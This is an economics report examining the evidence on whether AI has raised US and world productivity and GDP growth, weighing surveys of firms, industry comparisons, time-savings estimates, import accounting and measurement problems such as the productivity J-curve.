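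The improvement in TFP growth looks modest over a longer period. Growth of 1.0 per cent a year is close to the average of 0.9 per cent since 1987 and lower than the 1.3 per cent of 2000–07, when firms were learning to use the internet and the computers they had bought in the 1990s.

TFP growth also slowed as AI use spread. The table divides growth in US output per hour into its sources, in percentage points. The parts don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.

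| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP may not capture all of AI's effect on growth, because servers and software can raise output per hour through capital deepening alone. But the capital contribution also fell in 2025. Information-processing equipment, the category that includes servers, contributed 0.3 points to capital growth in 2024, less than in either of the previous two years.

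The 2025 figures are preliminary, and revisions are likely to affect the TFP estimate. For the latest year, the BLS divides capital into only 6 types instead of the usual 90. If firms moved their spending from long-lived machinery to servers that wear out in a few years, the preliminary estimate would miss the change. Short-lived equipment has to earn more each year to cover its cost, so it counts for more in the detailed estimate. Correcting this would raise the contribution of capital and lower TFP growth further. The productivity J-curve has the opposite effect, since measured TFP could be too low while firms are adopting AI.

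One year of TFP data can't settle much. TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in 2025 and could easily rise again. The weak figure is evidence against the claim that AI was already producing large efficiency gains across the economy, but an extra 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points from AI would have been too small to see in the data.

### Growth outside the United States

People all over the world can use the same AI models, so a large effect on growth should not be confined to one country. World growth was 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 3.5 per cent in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1 per cent in 2026. In the data Roodman used, world output grew by 3.7 per cent a year in 2000–19.

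A war and an oil shock have held growth down in 2026. The October forecast assumes that oil prices rise by nearly 41 per cent over the year, to an average of $96 a barrel, and that shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March 2027. IMF economists say that the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. But they are describing spending on AI equipment. Countries that make chips grow faster when other countries buy more of them, whether or not the chips make anyone more productive.

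The gains from this spending are concentrated. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of AI-related equipment, and 32 countries account for 95 per cent of world growth, compared with 54 in April. The IMF forecasts US GDP growth of 2.3 per cent in both 2026 and 2027. US business output has grown faster than that since late 2019, at 2.7 per cent a year, but GDP also includes government and other slow-growing parts of the economy.

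World growth figures can't rule out a small effect from AI. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in an economy that produces a fifth of world output, and nothing elsewhere, world growth would rise by 0.1 points. The IMF's forecast for 2026 moved by that much between July and October, and growth in 2025 turned out 0.3 points higher than the IMF had predicted that October. The world figures do rule out an acceleration anything like the Industrial Revolution's so far.

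In the UK, output per hour has been rising faster than it did soon after the pandemic, and there too the cause is disputed. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* argues that measured productivity improved because labour input stopped growing, while output grew more slowly than in the late 2010s. The institute wrote this before the ONS adopted its new method, but the new figures show much the same pattern. Between 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 7.9 per cent, only about 1.1 per cent a year, while hours fell by 0.9 per cent.

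If firms used AI to avoid hiring, they would produce more in fewer hours, which is still a productivity gain. But the same figures would result if less productive businesses closed or cut their staff. In the latest year output grew by 2.0 per cent and hours fell by 0.5 per cent. That combination is healthier but not clearly an acceleration, because output per hour had grown by 4.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

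### What firms say about AI

National statistics can't separate AI's effect on growth from other influences, so several research teams have surveyed the people who run firms. One survey covered nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The teams published the results in February 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Firm Data on AI*.

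In the survey, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had had no effect on their productivity or on employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only about an hour and a half a week. They expected that over the following three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent.

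This is the most direct evidence that AI had done little for most firms by the end of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the average. If 85 per cent of firms gained nothing and the other 15 per cent gained 4 per cent each, average productivity would be 0.6 per cent higher after three years, or 0.2 points a year. Executives may also miss small gains, since few firms measure output per hour and fewer still know what it would have been without AI. Even the expected gain of 1.4 per cent comes to less than 0.5 points a year, which would be a large part of the current US pickup but far short of a second Industrial Revolution.

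*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of US executives, found more positive results. Firms reported that they already see gains from AI and expect larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. Adoption is widespread but shallow, and firms' measured gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive. Either the gains take time to appear in measured results or executives are too optimistic. The gains also seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs.

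Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) that the productivity surge was hard to link to AI investment, and that companies "say they haven't seen the productivity yet". She was still optimistic and saw "green shoots". Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum had become more patient, and by June 2026 they thought most sectors were another two years away from notable gains.

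Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey. Adoption is about 20 per cent in the Census Bureau's survey and 58 to 78 per cent in others, according to the Federal Reserve paper, as reported by 金融界. The surveys differ in how they word their questions, which firms they sample and how they weight the answers. A survey that counts every firm equally will find less use than one that gives large firms more weight, because large firms are more likely to have adopted AI.

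Productivity depends more on how intensively people use AI than on whether their employer has it. By early 2026 more than 40 per cent of US workers used AI at work, but only about 10 per cent used it every day. Firms mostly used it in a few functions such as IT, marketing and finance, and comparatively little in research and development, where it could raise long-run growth the most.

As a rough calculation, suppose the tenth of workers who use AI daily get 5 per cent more done, and another 30 per cent who use it less often get 1 per cent more done. If these workers are otherwise average, total output per hour is 0.10 × 5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.8 per cent higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is slightly under 0.3 points a year, about a third of the US pickup.

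That figure assumes that people use all the time they save productively. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates make the same assumption. If workers spent half of the saved time on longer breaks or worthless tasks, the contribution would fall to between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year. If daily users got 15 per cent more done instead of 5, and wasted no time, it would be 0.6 points, which is most of the pickup.

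## The case that an AI-driven rise has begun

The best-known argument that AI's effect is already visible in the national figures comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. He made it in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible".

### Brynjolfsson's argument

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours, so anyone with data on jobs and output can estimate it before the official figure appears. Brynjolfsson started with the jobs data. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Employers had added 1.46 million in 2024. Output seemed to be growing at an annualised rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter.

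Brynjolfsson describes high output from much less labour as "the hallmark of productivity growth" (quoted in Carrigan 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*). He estimated productivity growth of roughly 2.7 per cent for 2025, which would be nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the past decade.

Brynjolfsson's last step was to credit AI. He argued that firms had finished much of the costly reorganisation that a new technology requires and were entering a "harvest phase". His evidence for this step was weaker. He had found a small group of "power users" who automate whole workflows with AI agents, but he accepted that many businesses still used AI very little. He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

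The downward revision of 403,000 jobs raises output per worker by only about a quarter of one per cent, because the United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs. Most of the 2.7 per cent therefore depended on output, and the 3.7 per cent figure for GDP growth was a forecast. The first official estimate, published later that month, showed GDP growing at a rate of only 1.4 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown.

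The table shows successive estimates of US productivity growth in 2025, in per cent. The annual average compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, and the last column compares only their final quarters.

| Estimate | Annual average | Fourth quarter on fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, February 2026 | 2.7 (basis not stated) | – |
| The Economist, February 2026 | 1.9 | – |
| BLS, March 2026 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
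| BLS, November 2026 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The first official figures supported Brynjolfsson's estimate on one measure but not on the other. After the November revision, both were 0.3 or 0.4 points below his estimate, though still well above the average of the previous decade. The revision also raised growth in 2024 to 3.2 per cent, which is a bigger problem for his argument because it means productivity growth slowed in the year he identified as the take-off.

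Growth was also weak just after the article appeared. Quartz (2026) reported that the BLS had cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent. The BLS has since raised that estimate to 1.4 per cent but lowered the figure for the previous quarter from 2.8 to 1.2 per cent. The harvest phase began with two quarters of growth at about the rate of the 2010s, before the jump to 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. AI use changes too gradually to explain swings of this size in either direction.

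The pattern that Brynjolfsson described has returned, however. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. But The Economist found that output growth had exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of all years since 1950.

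Tighter immigration rules could also explain slow hiring, because they have left fewer people to hire. Many of the missing workers would have had jobs in farming or construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their absence raises the national average for output per hour, as the loss of less-skilled jobs did in 2020.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a firm that helps businesses adopt AI. That is relevant to his claim, although anyone can check the jobs and output data he used. The Decoder's more substantial objection is that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, could be driving GDP growth.

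### Evidence from industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest where people use it most. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics found this pattern in information and communications technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He accepted that earlier job cuts had probably corrected for too much hiring during the pandemic. But the cuts continued while the industry boomed, and he concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth".

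The timing of the hiring slowdown counts against this. According to a presentation summarized in the minutes of an April 2026 meeting of an advisory panel at the New York Fed (2026), hiring had slowed more in the sectors most exposed to AI than elsewhere, but the gap had opened before the release of ChatGPT and had recently narrowed.

Researchers at the Kansas City Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, looked at the whole economy in February 2026. For each industry they took the percentage of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. They compared it with yearly growth in output per hour between late 2023 and mid-2025 and fitted a straight line:

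productivity growth = 0.80 + 0.20 × percentage of firms using AI

An industry where 20 per cent of firms used AI tended to grow 2 percentage points a year faster than one where 10 per cent did. The relationship is statistically significant, and AI use accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in growth between industries.

The slope is too steep to be mainly the effect of AI. If a tenth of an industry's firms use AI and produce a tenth of its output, their productivity would have to grow 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms' to add 2 points to the industry's growth. Even if they were large firms producing a third of the output, the gap would have to be 6 points. Executives surveyed around the end of 2025 expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over three years.

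Something else, possibly education, must therefore differ between these industries, and the fitted line includes no controls. *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* (Bass and Leukhina, 2025) found faster productivity growth in industries with more AI use, but also in those with more college graduates. The line also compares growth rates rather than changes in growth. Information and professional services, which use AI heavily, were already among the largest contributors to productivity growth in the 2010s.

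The Kansas City researchers dealt with this problem in a second comparison, which tested whether industries that used more AI had increased their contribution to national growth since the 2010s. AI use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, even though manufacturing used less AI. But a small industry could improve a great deal without changing this result much.

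The gains were also narrow. When the researchers ranked industries by contribution, those making up the bottom 64 per cent of the economy added nothing on balance. Some of the growth did come from industries where one would expect AI to have an effect. In the information sector, growth shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing. In professional services, it was concentrated in computer systems design and a mixed group of other services. Many people in these businesses write software, which is one of the main uses of AI at work.

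Syverson (2026) similarly compared each sector's contribution in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19, which are longer periods. Sectors that used AI more improved more, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with low AI use and a large improvement. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping it is risky. The only reason to leave it out is that it doesn't fit the pattern. Also, about half of the later period came before generative AI was widely used.

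Treating AI as part of software in general gives a much larger estimate. A speaker at MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, argued that AI already shows up in US productivity statistics. Software and software research contributed half of the 2 per cent average growth in output per hour in 2017–24, and half of the 1.2-point speed-up since 2012–17, or 0.6 points a year. That would be most of the current pickup, but it covers all software, and more than half of the period came before ChatGPT.

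### From hours saved to output

AI's effect can also be estimated from the amount of time it saves. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of working-age Americans. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and they used it in 6.3 per cent of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

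The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In the data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the answers add up to 2.17 per cent of everyone's work hours. Each hour of work with AI therefore saved about 0.34 hours, or 21 minutes. The effect on output is:

share of hours with AI × hours saved per hour of use × labour's share of costs

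= 0.063 × 0.344 × 0.527 = 0.011, or 1.1 per cent

The formula includes labour's share because saving people's time does not add machinery or buildings. The 52.7 per cent used here is the share of business output that went to workers in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in BLS data going back to 1947. Labour's share of costs is probably somewhat higher, because output also includes profit.

The conversion in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) gives a larger gain. The paper estimated that productivity rose by 1.1 per cent when workers were saving about 1.4 per cent of hours. At the same ratio, today's savings of 2.2 per cent of hours would raise productivity by 1.7 per cent. If firms eventually bought enough equipment to match the extra work their staff could do, the gain would reach 2.2 per cent.

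These are increases in the level of output since generative AI arrived. AI's contribution to a single year's growth depends on how much the time saved rose during that year. Time saved rose from 1.41 to 2.00 per cent of hours in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, which adds 0.59 × 0.527 = 0.31 points to growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026 it rose by 0.36 points, which adds 0.19 points to growth. AI would then account for between a quarter and two fifths of the 0.8-point pickup in US productivity growth.

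The Economist estimated that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to growth in the year before February 2026. AI-assisted work rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent of hours, and multiplying that rise by the efficiency gains of 15 to 30 per cent found in real workplaces gives a result close to the estimate. Allowing for labour's share of income would roughly halve that result.

The survey could understate the time saved by the heaviest users. Its top answer is "more than 4" hours saved a week, so a programmer whose AI agents did 20 hours of work is in the same group as someone who saved five. If 2 per cent of workers each saved 15 hours more than the survey records, total savings would rise by 0.02 × 15 ÷ 40 = 0.75 per cent of hours, a third more than the current estimate. Brynjolfsson's power users could therefore noticeably raise the total even if there are few of them. The survey would also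 miss software that serves customers without involving an employee.

There are stronger reasons to think the calculation's estimate is too high. People report on their own tasks and may not know how long colleagues spend checking or correcting their AI-assisted work. The time they save also has to go into something customers will pay for. If an accountant finishes a client's books on Wednesday instead of Friday, the firm's output per hour stays the same until it finds another client or pays for fewer hours.

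Workers who fill the time AI saves may also work longer. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, describes a study of 200 employees at a US technology company. They finished tasks faster with AI, then took on other work, had fewer breaks and worked longer hours. Any unrecorded extra hours would inflate measured productivity, as with remote work.

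### Furman's estimate

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks AI has raised productivity a little. In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that AI had clearly increased demand, through investment and the stock market. He believed that higher productivity was also starting to increase what the economy could supply, but called the signs of this "debatable and not large".

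In July he had told a reporter at a seminar that AI may have contributed about 0.5 percentage points to US productivity growth since 2019, and that it need not be the main cause of the pickup, according to Yicai's Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). The figure is cumulative, so on this estimate AI has raised output per hour by about 0.5 per cent in total. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the contribution is about 0.14 points a year.

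Furman's figure is a little under half of the 1.1 per cent calculated from hours saved. The two figures would match if slightly less than half of the saved time had turned into output, which is quite plausible.

Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it yet. Most have barely begun to use it. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and made large gains. If that tenth produced a tenth of national output and nothing changed elsewhere, those firms would have to become 5 per cent more productive to raise national productivity by 0.5 per cent. Furman expects the other firms to catch up, and thinks productivity growth could settle at around 2.5 per cent a year. He does not expect the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

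### AI or the shedding of surplus staff?

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers the most detailed rival explanation. Its author, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that firms kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Shrinking the surplus raises output per hour even without new technology.

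Luck tested this across industries against six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022, or where productivity sped up through 2024. Surplus labour in 2021 did predict where growth in hours slowed, even with a measure of AI exposure in the same regression.

This is good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, but weaker evidence that surplus staff explain the pickup. If an industry's hours were unusually high in 2021, for any reason including measurement error, it would look overstaffed that year and its hours would tend to grow more slowly afterwards. The data also end in 2024, and the share of work hours that AI saves has since risen by about half.

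Growth has also lasted longer than this explanation would suggest, because a firm can shed a surplus worker only once. Luck puts productivity growth at 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 and 2.4 per cent since 2022. An extra 1.1 points a year from mid-2022 to the third quarter of 2026 adds up to more than 4.5 per cent, so firms would have needed about that much surplus labour at the start. Output per hour fell by 1.5 per cent in 2022, whereas normal growth would have raised it by about the same amount. That suggests a surplus of around 3 per cent at most, since part of the fall came from low-paid services reopening. The remaining gain of at least 1.5 per cent is large enough to include both Furman's estimate and the one based on hours saved, but new businesses and ordinary investment could also explain it.

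Luck's comparison with the internet boom is less convincing. Output grew by about 5 per cent a year in 1995–2000, well above its usual 3 per cent, while output growth has barely changed this time. He takes this as a sign that falling hours are behind the recent productivity growth, as they were after the 2009 recession. But in the BLS figures hours are growing, though very slowly, by 0.4 per cent in 2025 and 0.2 per cent over the latest year. When low immigration limits the number of workers, even a real improvement in technology might only keep output growing at its old pace.

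Luck's other evidence is harder for supporters of the AI explanation to answer. Economists at the San Francisco Fed publish an estimate of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes a similar gap between labour productivity and TFP and points to capital deepening, some of which could come from spending on AI. But if AI were already making firms much more efficient with the equipment they have, TFP should have risen by more than it did.

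The two explanations also imply different rates of productivity growth once hiring recovers. If firms have only been running down surplus staff, growth should fall back towards its rate in the 2010s. If AI is responsible, output per hour would keep growing by more than 2 per cent a year even after employers return to hiring at a normal pace.

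## What GDP counts when AI is built and used

Both sides of the dispute rely on official estimates of output, which AI could distort in either direction. Firms' spending on foreign equipment for data centres can make AI's contribution to growth look much larger than it is, while GDP may miss part of what people gain from using AI.

### Data centres and imports

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up what people, firms and governments spend:

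GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports have a minus sign because the other terms already include them. If an American buys a Korean television, consumption rises by its price. Subtracting that price as an import leaves GDP unchanged, which is right because nobody in the United States made the television.

Suppose American firms spend $100 billion on data centres, $70 billion of it on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $70 billion, and GDP rises by $30 billion. In a $30 trillion economy that is 0.1 per cent, whereas counting the investment without subtracting imports would give 0.33 per cent. Data centre spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If firms spend the same amount the next year, they add nothing to growth, because the previous year's GDP already included spending at that level.

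The real import share may be higher than 70 per cent. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the import share of high-tech equipment at around 70 per cent until 2019 and almost 100 per cent by 2025. After subtracting exports, the share rose from 30 to 60 per cent. A Minneapolis Fed study reported by Fortune (2026) found that imports of AI-related goods had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, and all other imports by 3 per cent.

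The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to estimate its contribution from broader categories. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. They scaled the imports down by the share of capital goods in trade, because the trade figures also include laptops for consumers. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14.

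The accounts could also miss some AI investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that statisticians may record servers as running costs instead of long-lived equipment. If they count a $1 million server as an import but not as investment, GDP is $1 million too low. They may also miss some of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

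Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to true GDP since 2022 but only $45 billion to official GDP, according to a summary of a Fortune report. The $160 billion equals about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, so the official figures would be missing about 0.2 points.

### Would growth have been near zero without AI?

In September 2025 Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of that year, though it was only 4 per cent of GDP. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his finding that GDP excluding this investment grew at an annualised rate of 0.1 per cent. The calculation only removes one category of spending from the total and leaves everything else as it was, so it doesn't support the conclusion many people drew, that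 the economy would have stood still without AI.

The 92 per cent figure includes the imports that came with the investment. GDP grew at an average rate of 1.6 per cent in the first half of the year, so 92 per cent of growth is about 1.5 percentage points. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports and found contributions of about 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The average for the first half is 0.45 points, or 28 per cent of growth. They put the share over all three quarters at around 20 per cent, though their rounded figures imply closer to 15. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter.

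Shares of growth are also misleading when some parts of the economy are shrinking. Suppose GDP grows by 1 per cent, with consumption adding 1 point, investment adding 1 point and trade subtracting 1 point. Consumption accounts for 100 per cent of growth, and so does investment. S&P Global estimated that data centres and related high-tech spending made up 80 per cent of growth in private domestic demand in early 2025, but that measure leaves out trade.

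Without the AI boom, other spending would probably have been higher. Furman said that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what the boom added. If the boom added 0.45 percentage points and half of that would have been replaced, growth without it would have been about 1.4 per cent instead of 1.6. Even this may attribute too much growth to AI, since the investment category also includes ordinary office computers and software.

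### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman tried to estimate what would have happened without the boom, allowing for the boom's effects on interest rates and other spending. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. He measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction had risen above its 2015–22 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 per cent of it went on imports, with shares of about 90 per cent for computers, 80 per cent for communications equipment and 10 per cent for construction.

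In the simulation, the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Adding the stock-market boom, which gave people more wealth to spend, brought the total effects to 0.6 per cent and 0.3 points. The GDP figures are effects on the level of GDP after a little over two years, and amount to between 0.1 and 0.3 points of growth a year.

In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which reduces spending on things like housing. Something similar may be happening in practice. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. AI may not explain all of that fall. Spending on new offices is down, for example, which could also be due to remote work.

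Furman calls FRB/US "just one model", and it relies on patterns from past decades. Its result is still more useful than the 92 per cent figure, because it allows the rest of the economy to respond. But the simulation covers only demand and leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, so the 0.6 per cent isn't evidence that anyone has become more productive. The model predicts that if data-centre spending fell back to trend and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

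GDP also overstates the gain from a boom in short-lived equipment, because it doesn't subtract wear and tear. If $100 billion of servers last five years, firms must spend $20 billion a year to keep the same capacity, and GDP counts that spending as investment, as it does spending on new capacity. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income.

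### When AI services add to GDP

Once a data centre is running, its owner sells computing or AI services. If the buyer is a consumer, a government or a foreign firm, the sale adds directly to GDP. So does a sale to an AI company that uses the computing for research, because research counts as investment. If another American business buys the service to help make something else, the service is an intermediate input, like the flour in a loaf of bread.

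Suppose an insurer starts paying an American AI company $1 million a year but sells the same policies at the same prices. The AI company's value added rises by $1 million, the insurer's falls by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the insurer uses AI to produce more, or if the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

It isn't clear how much AI output goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on this but assumed the share was large, because most firms were only starting to use AI. They estimated that a rack of AI servers costing $4.5 million to install could earn between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year in rent, with running costs of $0.2 million. Revenue from new data centres could therefore soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. But the estimate uses quoted prices, although large customers negotiate discounts, and it assumes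 that customers rent every server all year.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead treat most AI production as an intermediate input. If they are right, AI services will raise GDP mainly by making other firms more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit much from a new technology. National accounts count spending on software and research as investment but treat most training and reorganisation as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured productivity.

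A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of services a year. In the second year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI instead of serving customers. The know-how they create is worth what it cost, $1 million. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new system raises the firm's sales by 3 per cent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
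| Staff serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Staff reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sales | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.3m |
| Know-how created | 0 | $1.0m | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $103,000 |
| Output per worker including know-how | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the second year and rises by 14 per cent in the third. If statisticians counted the know-how as output, productivity would be flat in the second year and rise by 3 per cent in the third. Measured growth is therefore too low while the firm is investing and too high afterwards.

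Total factor productivity (TFP) has a second problem. The firm's extra $300,000 of sales in the third year is a return on the know-how it paid for, just as a bakery's extra sales might be a return on a new oven. But the statistics don't count know-how as capital, so they attribute the extra sales to TFP. For the economy as a whole, the two errors combine roughly like this:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − s × growth in uncounted investment + r × growth in uncounted capital

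Here s is uncounted investment as a share of output, and r is the share of output that uncounted capital earns. Early on, investment in know-how grows quickly while the accumulated stock earns little, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off and the stock earns more, so measured growth is too high.

These errors can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the know-how that went with computer hardware and software would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. If that gap had built up evenly over 40 years, official TFP growth would have been almost 0.4 percentage points a year too low. The gap remained decades after firms began buying computers, so the later overstatement can take decades to appear.

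AI may be following the same pattern. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, describes firms diverting large resources into reorganisation and data infrastructure, and suggests that the economy may be near the bottom of the J-curve. The slowdown in TFP growth in 2025 is consistent with this, but also with AI having little effect. Only data on what firms spend on reorganisation could distinguish the two explanations.

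The J-curve can also explain only a limited amount of missing growth, because uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is rising. To lower measured growth by 1 percentage point in each of three years, uncounted investment would have to reach 3 per cent of GDP, or about $1 trillion a year, which is more than the $840 billion a year that American firms spend on data centres and the equipment in them. If the investment were all staff time, people would have to spend more than 5 per cent of working hours reorganising for AI, when they use generative AI in only 6.3 per cent of hours. An effect of 0.2 points a year is much more believable, because it would require about $200 billion of uncounted investment by the third year.

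The J-curve also works less well as an explanation if the benefits have already arrived. Brynjolfsson argued in February that firms have entered the harvest phase. If so, official figures may now overstate productivity growth.

### Better, cheaper and free services

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month two years in a row, but the chatbot does twice as much useful work in the second year. The price of a given amount of work has halved, so the same spending represents twice as much real output. If the price index treats the two subscriptions as the same product, it shows no change in price, and real output appears flat.

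A falling price can cause the same error. An agency that translates with AI might halve its prices and translate the same number of documents, so its revenue would halve. If the price index doesn't capture the price cut, the statistics will show the agency's output falling by half. Soto and colleagues point to this problem in services, where statisticians often have to infer output from revenue.

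Errors of this kind predate AI. Mobile phones entered the US consumer price index roughly a decade after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by about 80 per cent, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). In the 1990s, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index was missing quality improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5 per cent a year.

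If the statistics understate how much better this year's imported servers are, they understate real investment and real imports by about the same amount, so the error hardly changes GDP. Correcting it would still raise measured capital growth, because firms have more computing equipment than the statistics suggest. Since measured output would barely change, TFP growth would be lower.

Free services add nothing directly to GDP, however much people value them. Someone who used to pay an accountant $200 to prepare a tax return and now gets free help from a chatbot is better off, but GDP is $200 lower until the accountant finds other work. GDP leaves out less of the benefit when employees use a free chatbot to do more for paying customers, because it includes the extra sales.

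Byrne and colleagues argue that much of the value of free digital services lies outside what GDP is supposed to measure. People combine services such as Facebook with their own time to produce something they enjoy, as they do when they play football with their children, which GDP has never counted either. If AI mainly improves people's free time, it could make them much better off with little effect on GDP. That would be a gain in well-being, not an unrecorded rise in the kind of growth that historical GDP figures measure.

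### An upper bound of 4 percentage points

Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey made the most ambitious attempt to adjust AI output for quality. They used prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many AI models, to track the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, fell by 97 per cent a year. But the number of tokens models used per answer grew about 2.2 times a year, so the price of an answer of a given quality fell by less, at 94 per cent a year. In official statistics, price falls of even 20 to 30 per cent a year are extreme.

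They then estimated the value added by the US AI sector, counting both the services it sells and the training of new models. In dollars, it grew 145 per cent, from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025. After adjusting for quality, it grew about 2,660 per cent, or nearly 28-fold. They calculate that if all of the quality improvement had passed into the final goods and services people buy, real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

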